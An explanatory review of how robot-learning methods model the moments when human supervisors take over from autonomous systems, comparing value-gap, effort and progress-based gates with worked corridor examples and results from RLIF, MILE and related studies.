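# Models of When and Why Human Supervisors Take Over from Autonomous Systems

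## What a takeover records and what has to be assumed

Many machines now work under the supervision of a person who takes control if something goes wrong, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car or an operator beside a robot arm that packs boxes. A takeover is the moment when the supervisor replaces the machine's control with their own. Much of the research literature calls it an intervention. Takeovers exist for safety, but roboticists also use them as training data, reasoning that a person who grabs the wheel has shown something about how they want the car to drive.

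The record of a takeover contains the time, the situation and what the person did next, but not the reason. A driver may take over because the car is about to hit something, because it has crawled behind a lorry for two minutes, because the driver has never trusted it in rain, or by mistake. What can be learned about the driver depends on which of these happened, so anyone who builds an algorithm to learn from takeovers has to assume one explanation, or some mixture, whether or not they write the assumption down.

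### States, actions and values

The algorithms share a vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its actions. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and aims to collect as much as possible over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, and when γ is 1, it weighs all future rewards equally (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

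V(s) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The value gap between two actions in the same state is the difference in their Q values, which is how much expected reward the agent loses by choosing the worse one.

The following example illustrates these quantities with invented numbers. A cart drives straight along a corridor that ends in a drop. At each cell, it can continue straight or turn away, and a turn is less likely to succeed the closer the cart is to the edge.

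| Cells from the drop | Chance that a turn succeeds here | Cost of going one cell further before turning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0 (the edge) | 0 | – |

A successful turn earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 1, so the value of a position equals the chance of success for a driver who turns there at once. Going straight at 3 cells lowers that chance from 0.98 to 0.90, which is the 0.08 in the last column. (With γ at 0.9 the later turn would be worth only 0.81 and the cost would rise to 0.17, since discounting penalises delay even where delay is safe.)

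The last column is also based on the assumption that somebody turns the cart at the following cell, but the cart's own policy never turns. Under that policy, every position in the corridor is worth 0, and going straight at 3 cells is worth 0.98 less than turning. A supervisor who expects to be watching one cell later has reason to put the loss from going straight at 0.08, while one who is about to look away should put it at 0.98.

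Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a given reward to find a policy. Behaviour cloning copies the observed actions without inferring a reward. To infer the reward, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs a model of how reward produces behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that many combinations of a reward and a way of pursuing it usually fit the same behaviour, and that favouring simple explanations does not generally identify the true one.

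In the corridor, three different supervisors could leave the same record by letting the cart pass 4 cells and taking over at 3. One accepts a loss of 0.05 per cell, so 0.02 is fine and 0.08 is too much. Another accepts no loss, decides to act at 4 and needs one cell's worth of time to react. A third would accept 0.10 but misjudges the distance by a cell and mistakes 3 for 2.

### Gate, correction and silence

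*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the supervisor as two functions, a gate and a correction. The gate gives the probability that the supervisor takes over at a given moment, and the correction is what the supervisor does while in control. The robot's behavior is then a mixture, in which it takes the supervisor's action with the probability given by the gate and the machine's action otherwise. The term "gate" goes back at least to *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), which gives the gate a simple form. There, the supervisor has in mind a set of permitted states, takes over when the machine leaves it, steers back inside and then returns control to the machine.

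People can be good at noticing when a machine needs correcting but poor at correcting it, or the reverse. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right that something is wrong, but hard braking is a poor example for the car to learn from, because the car should avoid getting that close in the first place. Their simulations therefore let the supervisor judge the machine by one standard and correct it with a different, possibly much worse policy.

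Data from real supervisors support the split, at least on a small scale. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They scored the corrections with a value function from a separately trained reference policy. The corrections scored lower than both the reference policy's own actions and complete human demonstrations of the task. The value function is itself a learned estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that whatever a supervisor does after taking over is right.

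A typical log has one line per step. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) record the state, the machine's action, the person's action and the next state, leaving the person's action undefined when they did not intervene. A learner can use three things from such a log: when the supervisor took over, what correction they made, and the steps at which they watched without taking over. Kelly and colleagues train the policy on the corrections alone. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues use all three. They count the machine's early steps as good enough, the last steps before the takeover as bad, and the supervisor's actions as better than the alternatives in the same states.

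Most of the data comes from steps where the supervisor does not take over. In their simulated experiments, Korkmaz and Bıyık tuned the supervisor so that takeovers filled less than 30 per cent of the steps, to keep the setting realistic. They also use the other steps, arguing that a person who chose not to step in must have found the robot's actions good enough.

That inference holds only if the person was paying attention, which a log does not usually record. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that, during data collection, the expert failed to react in time on several occasions. On others, the expert saw the agent slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. The log shows no takeover in either case, but only in the second does this reflect the expert's judgement of the agent, which was roughly that it was doing badly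 but might not yet need correcting.

The inference also requires that the person knew what the robot was about to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık instead assume that the supervisor decides before seeing the robot's action, using a mental model of what it will probably do. This seems right for most robots, which do not signal each movement in advance. But then a supervisor who stays silent is approving the action they expected, which may not be the action the robot took. If the corridor's supervisor believes the cart will turn by itself at 3 cells, their silence at 4 doesn't show that they approve of a cart that never turns.

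These interpretations have already been applied to ordinary cars as well as robots. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) adopts the division into good and bad states, with the bad ones starting shortly before the driver steps in and ending shortly before the driver hands back control. It leaves out the imitation learning that went with the division, arguing that this works well only when an expert intervenes consistently. Ordinary drivers are unlikely to be that consistent.

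### Stopping, steering and answering a call

An emergency stop records when the supervisor intervenes but supplies no corrective action. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) describes it as a large red button that the supervisor presses when the robot leaves some set of acceptable states. The run then ends, and the robot collects no further reward. A press can therefore indicate only where the robot should not be.

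This can be enough if the robot has another source of information about the task. Ainsworth and colleagues assume that the robot already receives a reward signal, and they use the stops to reduce the set of states it has to explore. They prove that if the supervisor stops the robot only in states that an expert would never enter, the best policy left to the robot is at least as good as the expert. If the stops also block some states that the expert does visit, the best remaining policy falls short of the expert by at most ξ times H in a run of H steps with at most 1 unit of reward per step. Here ξ is the sum, over those states, of the probability that the expert visits each one during a run. For ξ = 0.01 and 100 steps, the loss is at most 1 unit out of a possible 100.

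Without a reward, the supervisor's stops convey much less. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid the stops learned to keep away from the ground, so it was never stopped again but also never landed.

One way to state the difference between a stop and a correction is to ask what else the supervisor could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, many of which nobody spells out. For a stop the set has two members, pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing stands for a path on which the robot halts and stays put until the end of the run; doing nothing stands for the path it was already following. The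 probability of a stop is then

P(stop) = exp(β · reward of halting) / [exp(β · reward of halting) + exp(β · reward of continuing)],

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. As β grows without limit the person always chooses correctly, and each stop becomes a hard constraint: halting must be worth at least as much as continuing. A physical correction is a choice from a far larger set, all the ways in which the person could have pushed the robot, and so it usually rules out more. Later work such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same two-option model for stops, next to a separate one for corrections.

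Applying the formula to the corridor shows a possible problem with the scoring that is not visible in the table. If the supervisor stops the cart at 3 cells, it earns 0 because it never completes a turn. A cart that drives over the edge also earns 0, so the formula predicts that the supervisor is equally likely to stop the cart or let it continue, whatever β is. A supervisor who presses the button every time is therefore evidence against the scoring, because they evidently consider a fall worse than a standstill. If the same supervisor instead takes the wheel and turns, the comparison is between 0.98 and 0, and the choice is consistent with the scoring.

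A person's choice of intervention can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided against correcting it. A stop therefore means something different when the person could have steered than when they had only a stop button, so a learning algorithm has to account for which controls were available.

Stopping can also be dangerous, although the two-option model treats it as a safe default. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) treats the emergency stop of a walking robot as a manoeuvre in its own right, with a learned policy for how to stop and a separate estimate of whether stopping is still possible. Pressing the stop button can make a humanoid fall if it is in mid-stride. The robot's actual path is then worse than the motionless one in the formula, and a supervisor who knows this may hold back from pressing the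 button.

In the takeovers described so far, the person decides when to step in. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, distinguishes three ways an expert can help a learner: the algorithm queries the expert for labels, the robot requests help, or the human takes control. Researchers call takeovers human-gated if the person decides and robot-gated if the machine does. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), a robot-gated method, a model estimates from camera images how far the task has advanced. A rule based on those estimates triggers the handover, for instance when the robot suddenly undoes progress.

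In a robot-gated system, software written by the designers triggers the handover based on the machine's own estimate of trouble, so only the correction that follows is evidence about the person. A learning algorithm that treated the handover itself as a human complaint would be training on the machine's own estimate.

Robot-gating spares the person from constant watching, but Spencer and colleagues object that it demands control inputs at sporadic moments and that people cope badly with this, while human-gating lets them choose a moment that suits them. Kelly and colleagues studied a related question by comparing their human-gated method with DAgger, an older method in which a weighted coin toss at each time step decides whether the expert's action or the learner's controls the car. The task was to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road, and all methods started from the same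 10,000 expert actions. In simulation, the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers guess that drivers felt a lag in the controls and steered worse because of it.

One kind of gate can also be used to set the other. Kelly and colleagues measured how much the learner's neural networks disagreed at each human takeover, and averaged the final quarter of these readings to get a danger level for the trained policy. The moments when people chose to take over therefore set the level for an automatic warning. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has no gate and instead blends the person's input with the policy's actions, so there is no moment of takeover to interpret and no clear period without intervention.

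### A gate without memory

A gate is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action. Pronovost and colleagues write it as a function φ(s, a) that gives the probability of a takeover for each state-action pair. In the corridor, with a cart that always goes straight, a Markovian gate is a list of four numbers, the chances of a takeover at 4, 3, 2 and 1 cells.

The Markov assumption lets an algorithm treat every logged step as a separate observation. A takeover at 3 cells is evidence only about going straight at 3 cells, however the cart got there. The assumption also rules out much ordinary human behaviour, such as losing patience. Zhu and colleagues instead model a supervisor with memory, who adds up the machine's errors over a window of recent steps and takes over once the sum passes a threshold. Many small errors can therefore trigger a takeover, just as one large error can.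 Suppose two carts are at 3 cells, one that started there and one that came from 4. A Markovian supervisor treats them alike, but one who keeps a running total has already added 0.02 for the second cart. The accumulated error is trivial in a corridor of four cells but might not be in one of four hundred.

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude from their recordings that real gates have memory, but much of the theory assumes that they don't. Pronovost and colleagues use the Markovian (memoryless) form for their proofs, but include supervisors with a reaction delay in their experiments.

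### Taking over at three cells

Now suppose the cart starts at 4 cells and goes straight while the supervisor watches without intervening. At 3 cells, the supervisor takes over and successfully turns the cart. What information does the takeover provide?

An imitator, which learns only from corrections, as in the method of Kelly and colleagues, learns from this takeover to turn at 3 cells. It learns nothing about 4 cells, so there it still follows its prior policy, the behaviour it had before the takeover, and goes straight. It will turn where the supervisor turned and succeed 98 times in 100.

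A learner that avoids penalties learns from the timing of a takeover. Luo and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Here, that step was going straight at 4 cells, so the cart learns to avoid it. If the cart turns at 4 cells instead, it succeeds every time and outperforms its teacher. But the penalty only marks what to avoid, so a cart that could also park at 4 cells would avoid the penalty equally well by staying parked there permanently.

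A constraint-learner based on the interaction model of Spencer and colleagues also uses the steps where the supervisor did not intervene. It infers that going straight at 4 was good enough because nobody objected, that going straight at 3 was not, and that turning at 3 is better. The cart may therefore take any action at 4 but must turn at 3. In practice, their algorithm also labels some last fraction of the machine's own steps as bad. This log contains only one such step, so the chosen fraction determines whether going straight at 4 is labeled good enough or bad.

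The penalty-avoider therefore counts the step as a mistake, while the plain constraint reading counts it as acceptable and the imitator does not evaluate it. All three use the same log, so choosing among them requires knowing why the supervisor took over at 3 cells rather than 4 or 2, which the log does not record.

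## The value gap: taking over when the system's action is worse by more than a threshold

The simplest explanation for a takeover at 3 cells is that going straight from there would lose too much reward. The supervisor compares the machine's next action with the one they would take, and takes over when the machine's expected reward is lower by more than a threshold. Researchers who build on this idea disagree about whose estimate of the reward to use, whether the supervisor sees the machine's action or has to guess it, and what the threshold represents.

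### The gate in RLIF

Luo and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for simulated supervisors. In state s, the machine's policy π would take the action π(s), while the supervisor's own policy π_exp would take π_exp(s). A reference value function, Q_ref, scores both actions:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

The supervisor should take over when the value gap exceeds the threshold δ, and follows this rule with probability β. This β is not the reliability parameter in the formula for emergency stops. Luo and colleagues set β to 0.95, so their supervisor takes over, on average, at 95 of every 100 steps where the gap exceeds δ and mistakenly at 5 of every 100 where it doesn't.

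For the corridor, let Q_ref belong to a driver who turns at the next opportunity. The gaps are then 0.02 at 4 cells, 0.08 at 3, 0.20 at 2 and 0.70 at 1. A threshold of 0.05 opens the gate at 3 cells, 0.15 opens it at 2, and 0.5 opens it at 1. Adding the noise spreads the takeovers out. For a cart that starts at 4 cells and always goes straight, the chances are:

| δ | Takeover at 4 | at 3 | at 2 | at 1 | Cart goes over the edge |
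|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 90.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.15 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 85.7% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 81.5% | 4.3% |

Under this model, a learner can infer a lot about δ from one takeover. A takeover at 3 cells is 19 times as likely if δ is 0.05 as under either larger threshold. But the learner has to know Q_ref to infer δ this way. If the supervisors score the cart by what it will do when left alone, going straight is worth 0 everywhere, the gap at 4 cells is 1.00, and all three try to take over immediately.

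Luo and colleagues found a relative threshold effective in practice. The gate opens when α × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)), with α at 0.97, so the machine's action must be worth less than 97 per cent of the supervisor's. In the corridor, the gate opens at 3 cells, where going straight is worth 92 per cent as much as turning, but not at 4 cells, where it is worth 98 per cent as much. With a ratio, the researcher doesn't have to choose a new δ for each task's reward scale, but the method only works for positive values. If both actions are worth −10, then 0.97 × −10 is −9.7, which is greater than −10, so the gate opens even when the machine does exactly what the supervisor would do.

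The random part of the gate is cruder than human error. In Luo and colleagues' physical experiment, a person supervised a robot arm that acted ten times a second in runs of at most 50 steps. At that speed, the simulated gate would interrupt a robot that made no mistakes after two seconds on average, and at least once in 92 per cent of full-length runs. Its misses would last a tenth of a second each, whereas a distracted person misses many steps in a row.

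The rule doesn't require Q_ref to reflect the supervisor's own skill, so the policy behind it can be much better than π_exp. The rule can therefore describe people who notice mistakes better than they correct them. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with the example of Usain Bolt, whose coach does not need to outrun him.

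When a supervisor's judgement and skill differ greatly, the rule makes a clumsy supervisor wait the longest to take over. Suppose the supervisor's own turns succeed only half as often as the corridor table gives. At 3 cells their turn is worth 0.49, but going straight is worth 0.90, because Q_ref is based on a skilled driver making the next turn. At 2 cells the values are 0.45 and 0.70. The gate opens other than by chance only at 1 cell, where turning is worth 0.35 and going straight is worth 0.

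### Different motions of equal value

An older and simpler gate compares the system's action directly with the supervisor's, and the supervisor takes over when the two differ by more than a set amount. Luo and colleagues used this gate for the simulated supervisors in the imitation methods they compared with their own method. It needs no value function, but it can fail badly when a task has more than one good solution.

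Suppose a car approaches an obstacle that it can pass on either side. Steering 30 degrees left or right succeeds 95% of the time, and driving straight always ends in a crash. The supervisor would steer right. If the car steers left, the action gap is 60 degrees and the value gap is zero. If it drives straight, the action gap is only 30 degrees, but the value gap is 0.95. A rule that triggers a takeover at an action gap of 45 degrees would therefore interrupt the left turn and allow the crash.

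The same confusion can affect the learned policy. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the example of imitating a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. If the learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width around a single steering angle, the best fit steers between the two and the car hits the obstacle. *ElevateHead* (2026) measured the effect in a simple two-dimensional task with 400 demonstrations for each setting. When the demonstrations all took one route, policies that average the demonstrated actions did about as well as policies that sample one of them. When the demonstrations took two routes, the sampling policies succeeded 72 percentage points more often on average. This advantage disappeared when the path midway between the two routes also reached the goal.

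Xue and colleagues compared the two gates directly, with a trained program as the teacher and another program as the learner. Their action gate opens when the learner's policy gives too little probability to the actions the teacher would take. Their value gate opens when

V_teacher(s) − E[Q_teacher(s, a)] > ε,

where a follows the learner's policy and ε is the threshold. In their driving example, a slow vehicle blocks the lane, the learner wants to overtake, and the cautious teacher wants to stay behind. The action gate opens every time, so the car never completes an overtake and never collects the data to learn one. The value gate stays shut as long as the teacher's value function rates the overtake highly enough. In their driving simulator, the rate of takeovers fell quickly under the value gate and remained high under an earlier method that compares actions.

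They also prove that the return from shared driving is at least the teacher's return minus ε/(1 − γ). This holds because each step under the learner's control loses at most ε in expected value, and the discounted steps add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.05, the shortfall is at most 5 units of reward. The guarantee for the action gate loosens with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 instead of 100 at the same γ. That guarantee also limits how far the return from shared driving can exceed the teacher's.

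These results are for programs that apply a gate consistently. A human passenger who prefers to stay behind the lorry may well grab the wheel when the car pulls out, regardless of the value of overtaking. Teegavarapu and colleagues found a related mismatch in data from real supervisors. The supervisors' corrections and the robot's final policy both succeeded roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but they often used different actions in the same states. The researchers attribute this to tasks with several solutions, such as grasping an object from its left or right side.

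### MILE: a guess about the robot and a cost of acting

The rule in RLIF assumes that the supervisor knows which action the machine will take. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor guesses it instead, and make the gate a smooth function so that a learner can fit it to data. The corridor can illustrate each step of their derivation if a successful turn earns 50 points instead of 1, because the formulas depend on the unit of reward. At 3 cells, turning is then worth 49 points and going straight is worth 45.

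They start with the nominal action, which is what the person would do if they took over. The person is a noisy expert who chooses better actions more often:

π_h(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. At 3 cells, the person's nominal action is to turn with probability 0.982 and to go straight with probability 0.018. Under the original scoring, with 1 point for a turn, the same formula would give 0.52 and 0.48, which is close to a coin toss.

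The person also has a mental model π̂ of the robot, which assigns a probability to each action the robot might take. Averaging Q over π̂ gives the value they expect from leaving the robot alone. If they are sure the cart will go straight, that value is 45.

The decision itself follows the probit model, a standard model of yes-or-no choices:

P(takeover | nominal action a, s) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

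where a′ now follows π̂. Φ(x) is the chance that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below x, which is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.84 at x = 1. The number c is the effort of taking over. The formula describes a person who estimates the value gap with some random error and acts if the estimate exceeds c. With c at 3 points, someone whose nominal action is to turn takes over at 3 cells with probability Φ(49 − 45 − 3) = 0.84.

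Averaging over the nominal actions gives the gate. In the corridor, the chance of a takeover is 1.7 per cent at 4 cells, 83 per cent at 3 and almost 100 per cent at 2. If c rises to 8 points, the takeover moves from 3 cells to 2. The supervisor's mental model can matter as much as c. A supervisor who thinks the cart has a 90 per cent chance of turning by itself at 3 cells expects 48.6 points from leaving it alone, so their chance of taking over there drops from 83 to about 0.5 per cent.

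The learner doesn't know the person's Q, but it can do without it. Taking logarithms of the formula for the nominal action gives ln π_h(a | s) = Q(s, a) − ln Σ exp Q(s, a′). The last term is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels when one action is subtracted from another:

ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

At 3 cells, ln 0.982 − ln 0.018 is 4.0, the same as 49 − 45. Putting this into the probit formula leaves a gate that contains only policies and the constant c:

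P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) · Φ(E[ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)] − c),

where the sum runs over the nominal actions a, and a′ again follows π̂.

Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network as the mental model and another as the person's policy, which is also the policy the robot will use. Half of the training objective rewards the networks for predicting at which steps the person took over, and the other half rewards the policy for reproducing the corrections. Steps without a takeover count in the first half, so they also change the robot's policy. After training, Korkmaz and Bıyık discard the mental model.

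The substitution is exact only if people choose by the softmax formula and the network can represent the resulting distribution. Many policies for continuous control are bell curves around one preferred action. The log-probability of any other action then falls with the square of its distance from the preferred one, so the supposed value gap is really an action gap. If the curve is centred on passing the obstacle on the right, passing on the left gets very little probability, and the gate predicts a takeover even though passing on the left is a good manoeuvre.

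Korkmaz and Bıyık make a smaller approximation when they model the probability of each correction as its nominal probability times the overall chance of a takeover. Under their gate, a person whose nominal action is poor has less reason to take over, so the corrections that occur should be better than the average nominal action. At 4 cells, the nominal action is a turn 73 per cent of the time, but turns would make up 98 per cent of the takeovers that the gate produces.

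### How well MILE learns, and how well it predicts people

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on landing a spacecraft and on three tasks for a robot arm: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. The simulated supervisor was a well-trained policy that took over according to their gate. Its mental model was a copy of the robot's initial policy, fitted to 100 recorded runs. On the arm tasks, the robot learned once from 15 runs, and the researchers gave the competing methods the same number of takeovers. MILE had the highest success rate in every task, tied with three imitation methods on the lander and with RLIF on the peg.

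They also repeated the drawer and peg tasks over 20 rounds of one run each. Within ten rounds, MILE matched the success rate of the supervisor it was learning from, and then exceeded it. In the drawer task, they also gave the competing methods up to five complete demonstrations, and MILE did at least as well without any.

In these simulations, the method learns efficiently from a supervisor who behaves as it assumes. The simulations don't test whether people behave that way, because the simulated supervisor takes over according to the same formula that the method uses to interpret takeovers.

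Two experiments with people address this more directly. In one, a person supervised a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole of a wooden box. The initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE reached a success rate of 80 per cent, while the imitation methods barely improved.

The other experiment tested the gate. Ten participants, aged 20 to 28, first watched three runs of the initial policy on the same block task to learn what the robot could do. They then supervised it for five runs before a single round of training, and later for five rounds of two runs with training after each. Nobody told them how often to take over, and their takeover rate was about 30 to 40 per cent. MILE predicted the takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than a rule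 that always predicts no takeover, which would be right at 60 to 70 per cent of steps at that rate. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

So the gate captures something about when people act. But neither competitor was based on a different theory of takeovers, and the neural network had only a few earlier runs to learn from. The study does not distinguish a value gap from other reasons that would lead to takeovers at similar moments.

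### A limit fitted from takeovers

In RLIF and MILE, the researcher sets the threshold, δ or c, by hand. Kelly and colleagues had already tried in 2018 to estimate a limit from a person's behaviour. Their gate relies on a permitted set that exists only in the supervisor's mind, so they looked for a quantity inside the system that would indicate the set's boundary.

The quantity they chose is doubt, their name for disagreement among the learner's neural networks. It is usually high when the learner has seen few similar situations. The threshold τ is the danger level mentioned earlier, the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers. They left out earlier takeovers because those came from cruder versions of the policy, which resemble the final one less.

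To test τ, they started the trained policy in simulated situations with obstacles within 8 metres and speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second. Where doubt was below τ, the car collided about once every 1,650 metres. Where doubt was above τ, it collided about once every 130 metres and left the road about once every 80 metres. They then used doubt to sort points on the map into free road and occupied space for 40 random layouts of obstacles. The fitted τ did about as well as any other threshold on every measure they examined.

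That is good evidence that the limit is useful for predicting trouble. It is weaker evidence about the supervisor, who never saw the doubt and may have reacted to something else that tended to rise with it. Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers used to compute it happened at doubt levels that the rule would classify as safe. The method also fails when the networks all make the same mistake. If every network in the corridor cart has learned to go straight, doubt is 0 at all four cells, so the fitted threshold is 0 wherever the supervisor took over, and the rule classifies the whole corridor as safe.

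### Tolerance, confidence and effort

Kelly and colleagues' threshold measures the machine's unfamiliarity with a situation. The thresholds in the value-gap models are about the person, but their meaning varies. δ looks like a tolerance, the amount of loss the supervisor accepts, though Luo and colleagues call it the expert's "confidence level". In MILE, c is effort. USC RASC, the robotics centre at Korkmaz and Bıyık's university, explains that c is high when taking over is physically or mentally demanding. It also describes a robot arm moving quickly towards a glass on a countertop. Most people would step in if the glass were full of water, and fewer would if it were empty, because a spill matters more than a toppled glass. The value gap differs between the full and empty glass, but the effort of taking over is the same.

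These meanings can produce identical logs. Suppose three supervisors all take over at 2 cells. Ann accepts any loss up to 0.15. Ben accepts no loss, but he sees the corridor through fog, so his estimates of the gap have a typical error of 0.05, and he wants to be 95 per cent sure that turning is better. He therefore needs an estimated gap of at least 0.082, and the gap at 3 cells is only 0.08. Carla also accepts no loss and sees perfectly, but she counts reaching for the wheel as a loss of 0.15.

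If the fog lifts and Ben's typical error falls to 0.02, he will take over at 3 cells. If instead a better control lever cuts Carla's effort to 0.07, she will take over at 3 cells. In each case the other two will not change, so Ann will still take over at 2.

A learner that misjudges the threshold will draw the wrong conclusion when a supervisor doesn't take over. Ann doesn't mind the cart going straight at 3 cells. Carla would prefer that it turn, but not enough to take over and turn it herself. If the cart treats her not taking over as approval, it will keep going straight at 3 cells, even though it could turn without any effort from her.

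People seem to differ in their effort thresholds. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports a pilot study in which ten participants chose whether to spend effort compensating for a robot that might disturb their movement. Five always compensated, however unlikely the disturbance. The other five compensated more often as the probability rose, as an effort threshold predicts, but they compensated too rarely when the probability was 10 per cent, and more than half of them overreacted when it was high. The sample is small and the task differs from a takeover, but a single effort cost for everyone would fit these data poorly.

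The fitted values of c in MILE are hard to interpret as the effort of taking over. Korkmaz and Bıyık used 3 for the lander, 60 for the drawer, 75 for the peg and 150 for the button, because log-probabilities have different scales in different tasks. They also widened the bell curve to a standard deviation of 75 to 200 in the arm tasks. With the peg values, which make the model trainable, the formula gives a takeover chance of about one third even when the person expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would.

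### Does the supervisor know Q, foresee the action and judge each step alone?

The value-gap models need a supervisor who can estimate values, and in simulation the quality of those estimates matters a great deal. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with a weak supervisor of a simulated walking robot, replacing a good Q_ref with a poor one lowered the learned policy's score from 103 to 34, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

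The closest test on real people is whether their corrections were improvements. In the recordings of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. If people took over exactly when their own action was better, the figure would be close to 100. But the scores are only estimates, and a noisy gate would also lower the figure. If β is 0.95 and the gap exceeds δ at one step in 20, half of all takeovers in RLIF's model would be accidental. The result is therefore evidence against a precise value gate, but it doesn't rule out a very noisy one.

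The supervisor also needs to predict what the machine will do. MILE requires only a prediction, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that it is accurate, which they list as a limitation. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines what might make predictions better or worse. The researchers expected that legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal early, would help people judge sooner whether a correction was necessary. They also expected people to trust a highly competent robot so much that they would keep predicting success until it was too late to correct a failure. If so, a supervisor's decision not to intervene would be least informative for robots that usually do well.

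Finally, the gate compares δ with the value gap at each step alone, so the effect of a given δ depends on how often the machine acts. If every corridor cell is split into ten short steps and its value gap is spread evenly across them, the gap for going straight is about 0.008 per step in the stretch from 3 cells to 2, and 0.07 per step in the last stretch. A supervisor with δ at 0.05 who took over at 3 cells would now wait until the final cell, and one with δ at 0.15 would never take over except by accident. Real supervisors surely don't become more patient because a robot's controller runs faster, so they must be adding up gaps or comparing actions over some longer period.

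*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that the timing of people's corrections depended on the robot's preceding path as well as its current state, and that a model with several features of the motion predicted this timing better than a model built on optimality alone. People appeared to pay less attention to the robot's distance from the goal than to whether it was moving efficiently and in the right direction. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model does not account for people who wait to see whether a robot will recover, although in most of their experiments the networks received the previous three states along with the current one. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, a gate based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than one based on the value gap.

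## Do people respond to single bad actions or to stalled progress?

The value-gap gates evaluate one action at a time. A supervisor might instead judge the last few seconds, and tolerate any number of clumsy movements as long as the robot seems to be making progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded real supervisors partly to find out which description is more accurate.

### Eight supervisors and a robot that was still learning

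Their eight participants had all operated robots remotely before. They watched a simulated arm learn each task by trial and error through two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one of the gripper, and could take over with a 3D mouse. The researchers used a reference policy they had trained on each task to estimate two values. Q* is the value of an action and V* is the value of a state, if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. The only reward came on finishing the task, and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so V* roughly measures how many steps away success is. V* is about 0.90 at 10 steps from success and about 0.61 at 50 steps.

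The researchers divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best available action, V*. This ratio was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times. The change in V* over the preceding steps did differ, with V* levelling off or falling before people took over. This pattern held for every participant and every task.

The scale of the ratio partly explains the first result. With γ at 0.99, an action that wastes one step lowers the ratio only to 0.99. A single action has to set the robot back by more than three steps to push the ratio below 0.97, the threshold Luo and colleagues used in RLIF. Few movements that last a fraction of a second do that, unless the arm drops something. Almost every action therefore scores close to 1, so the ratio had little chance of separating takeovers from the rest.

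### The progress model

Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the single-step comparison with a gate that looks back over k steps:

P(takeover at step t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The left side of the inequality is the progress made over the window, and δ is the least progress the supervisor will tolerate. α and β are fixed probabilities, unrelated to the earlier α and β. The researchers tried every k from 1 to 32 with values of δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted when people took over. They used the same pair for all tasks and participants, hoping it would carry over to new tasks.

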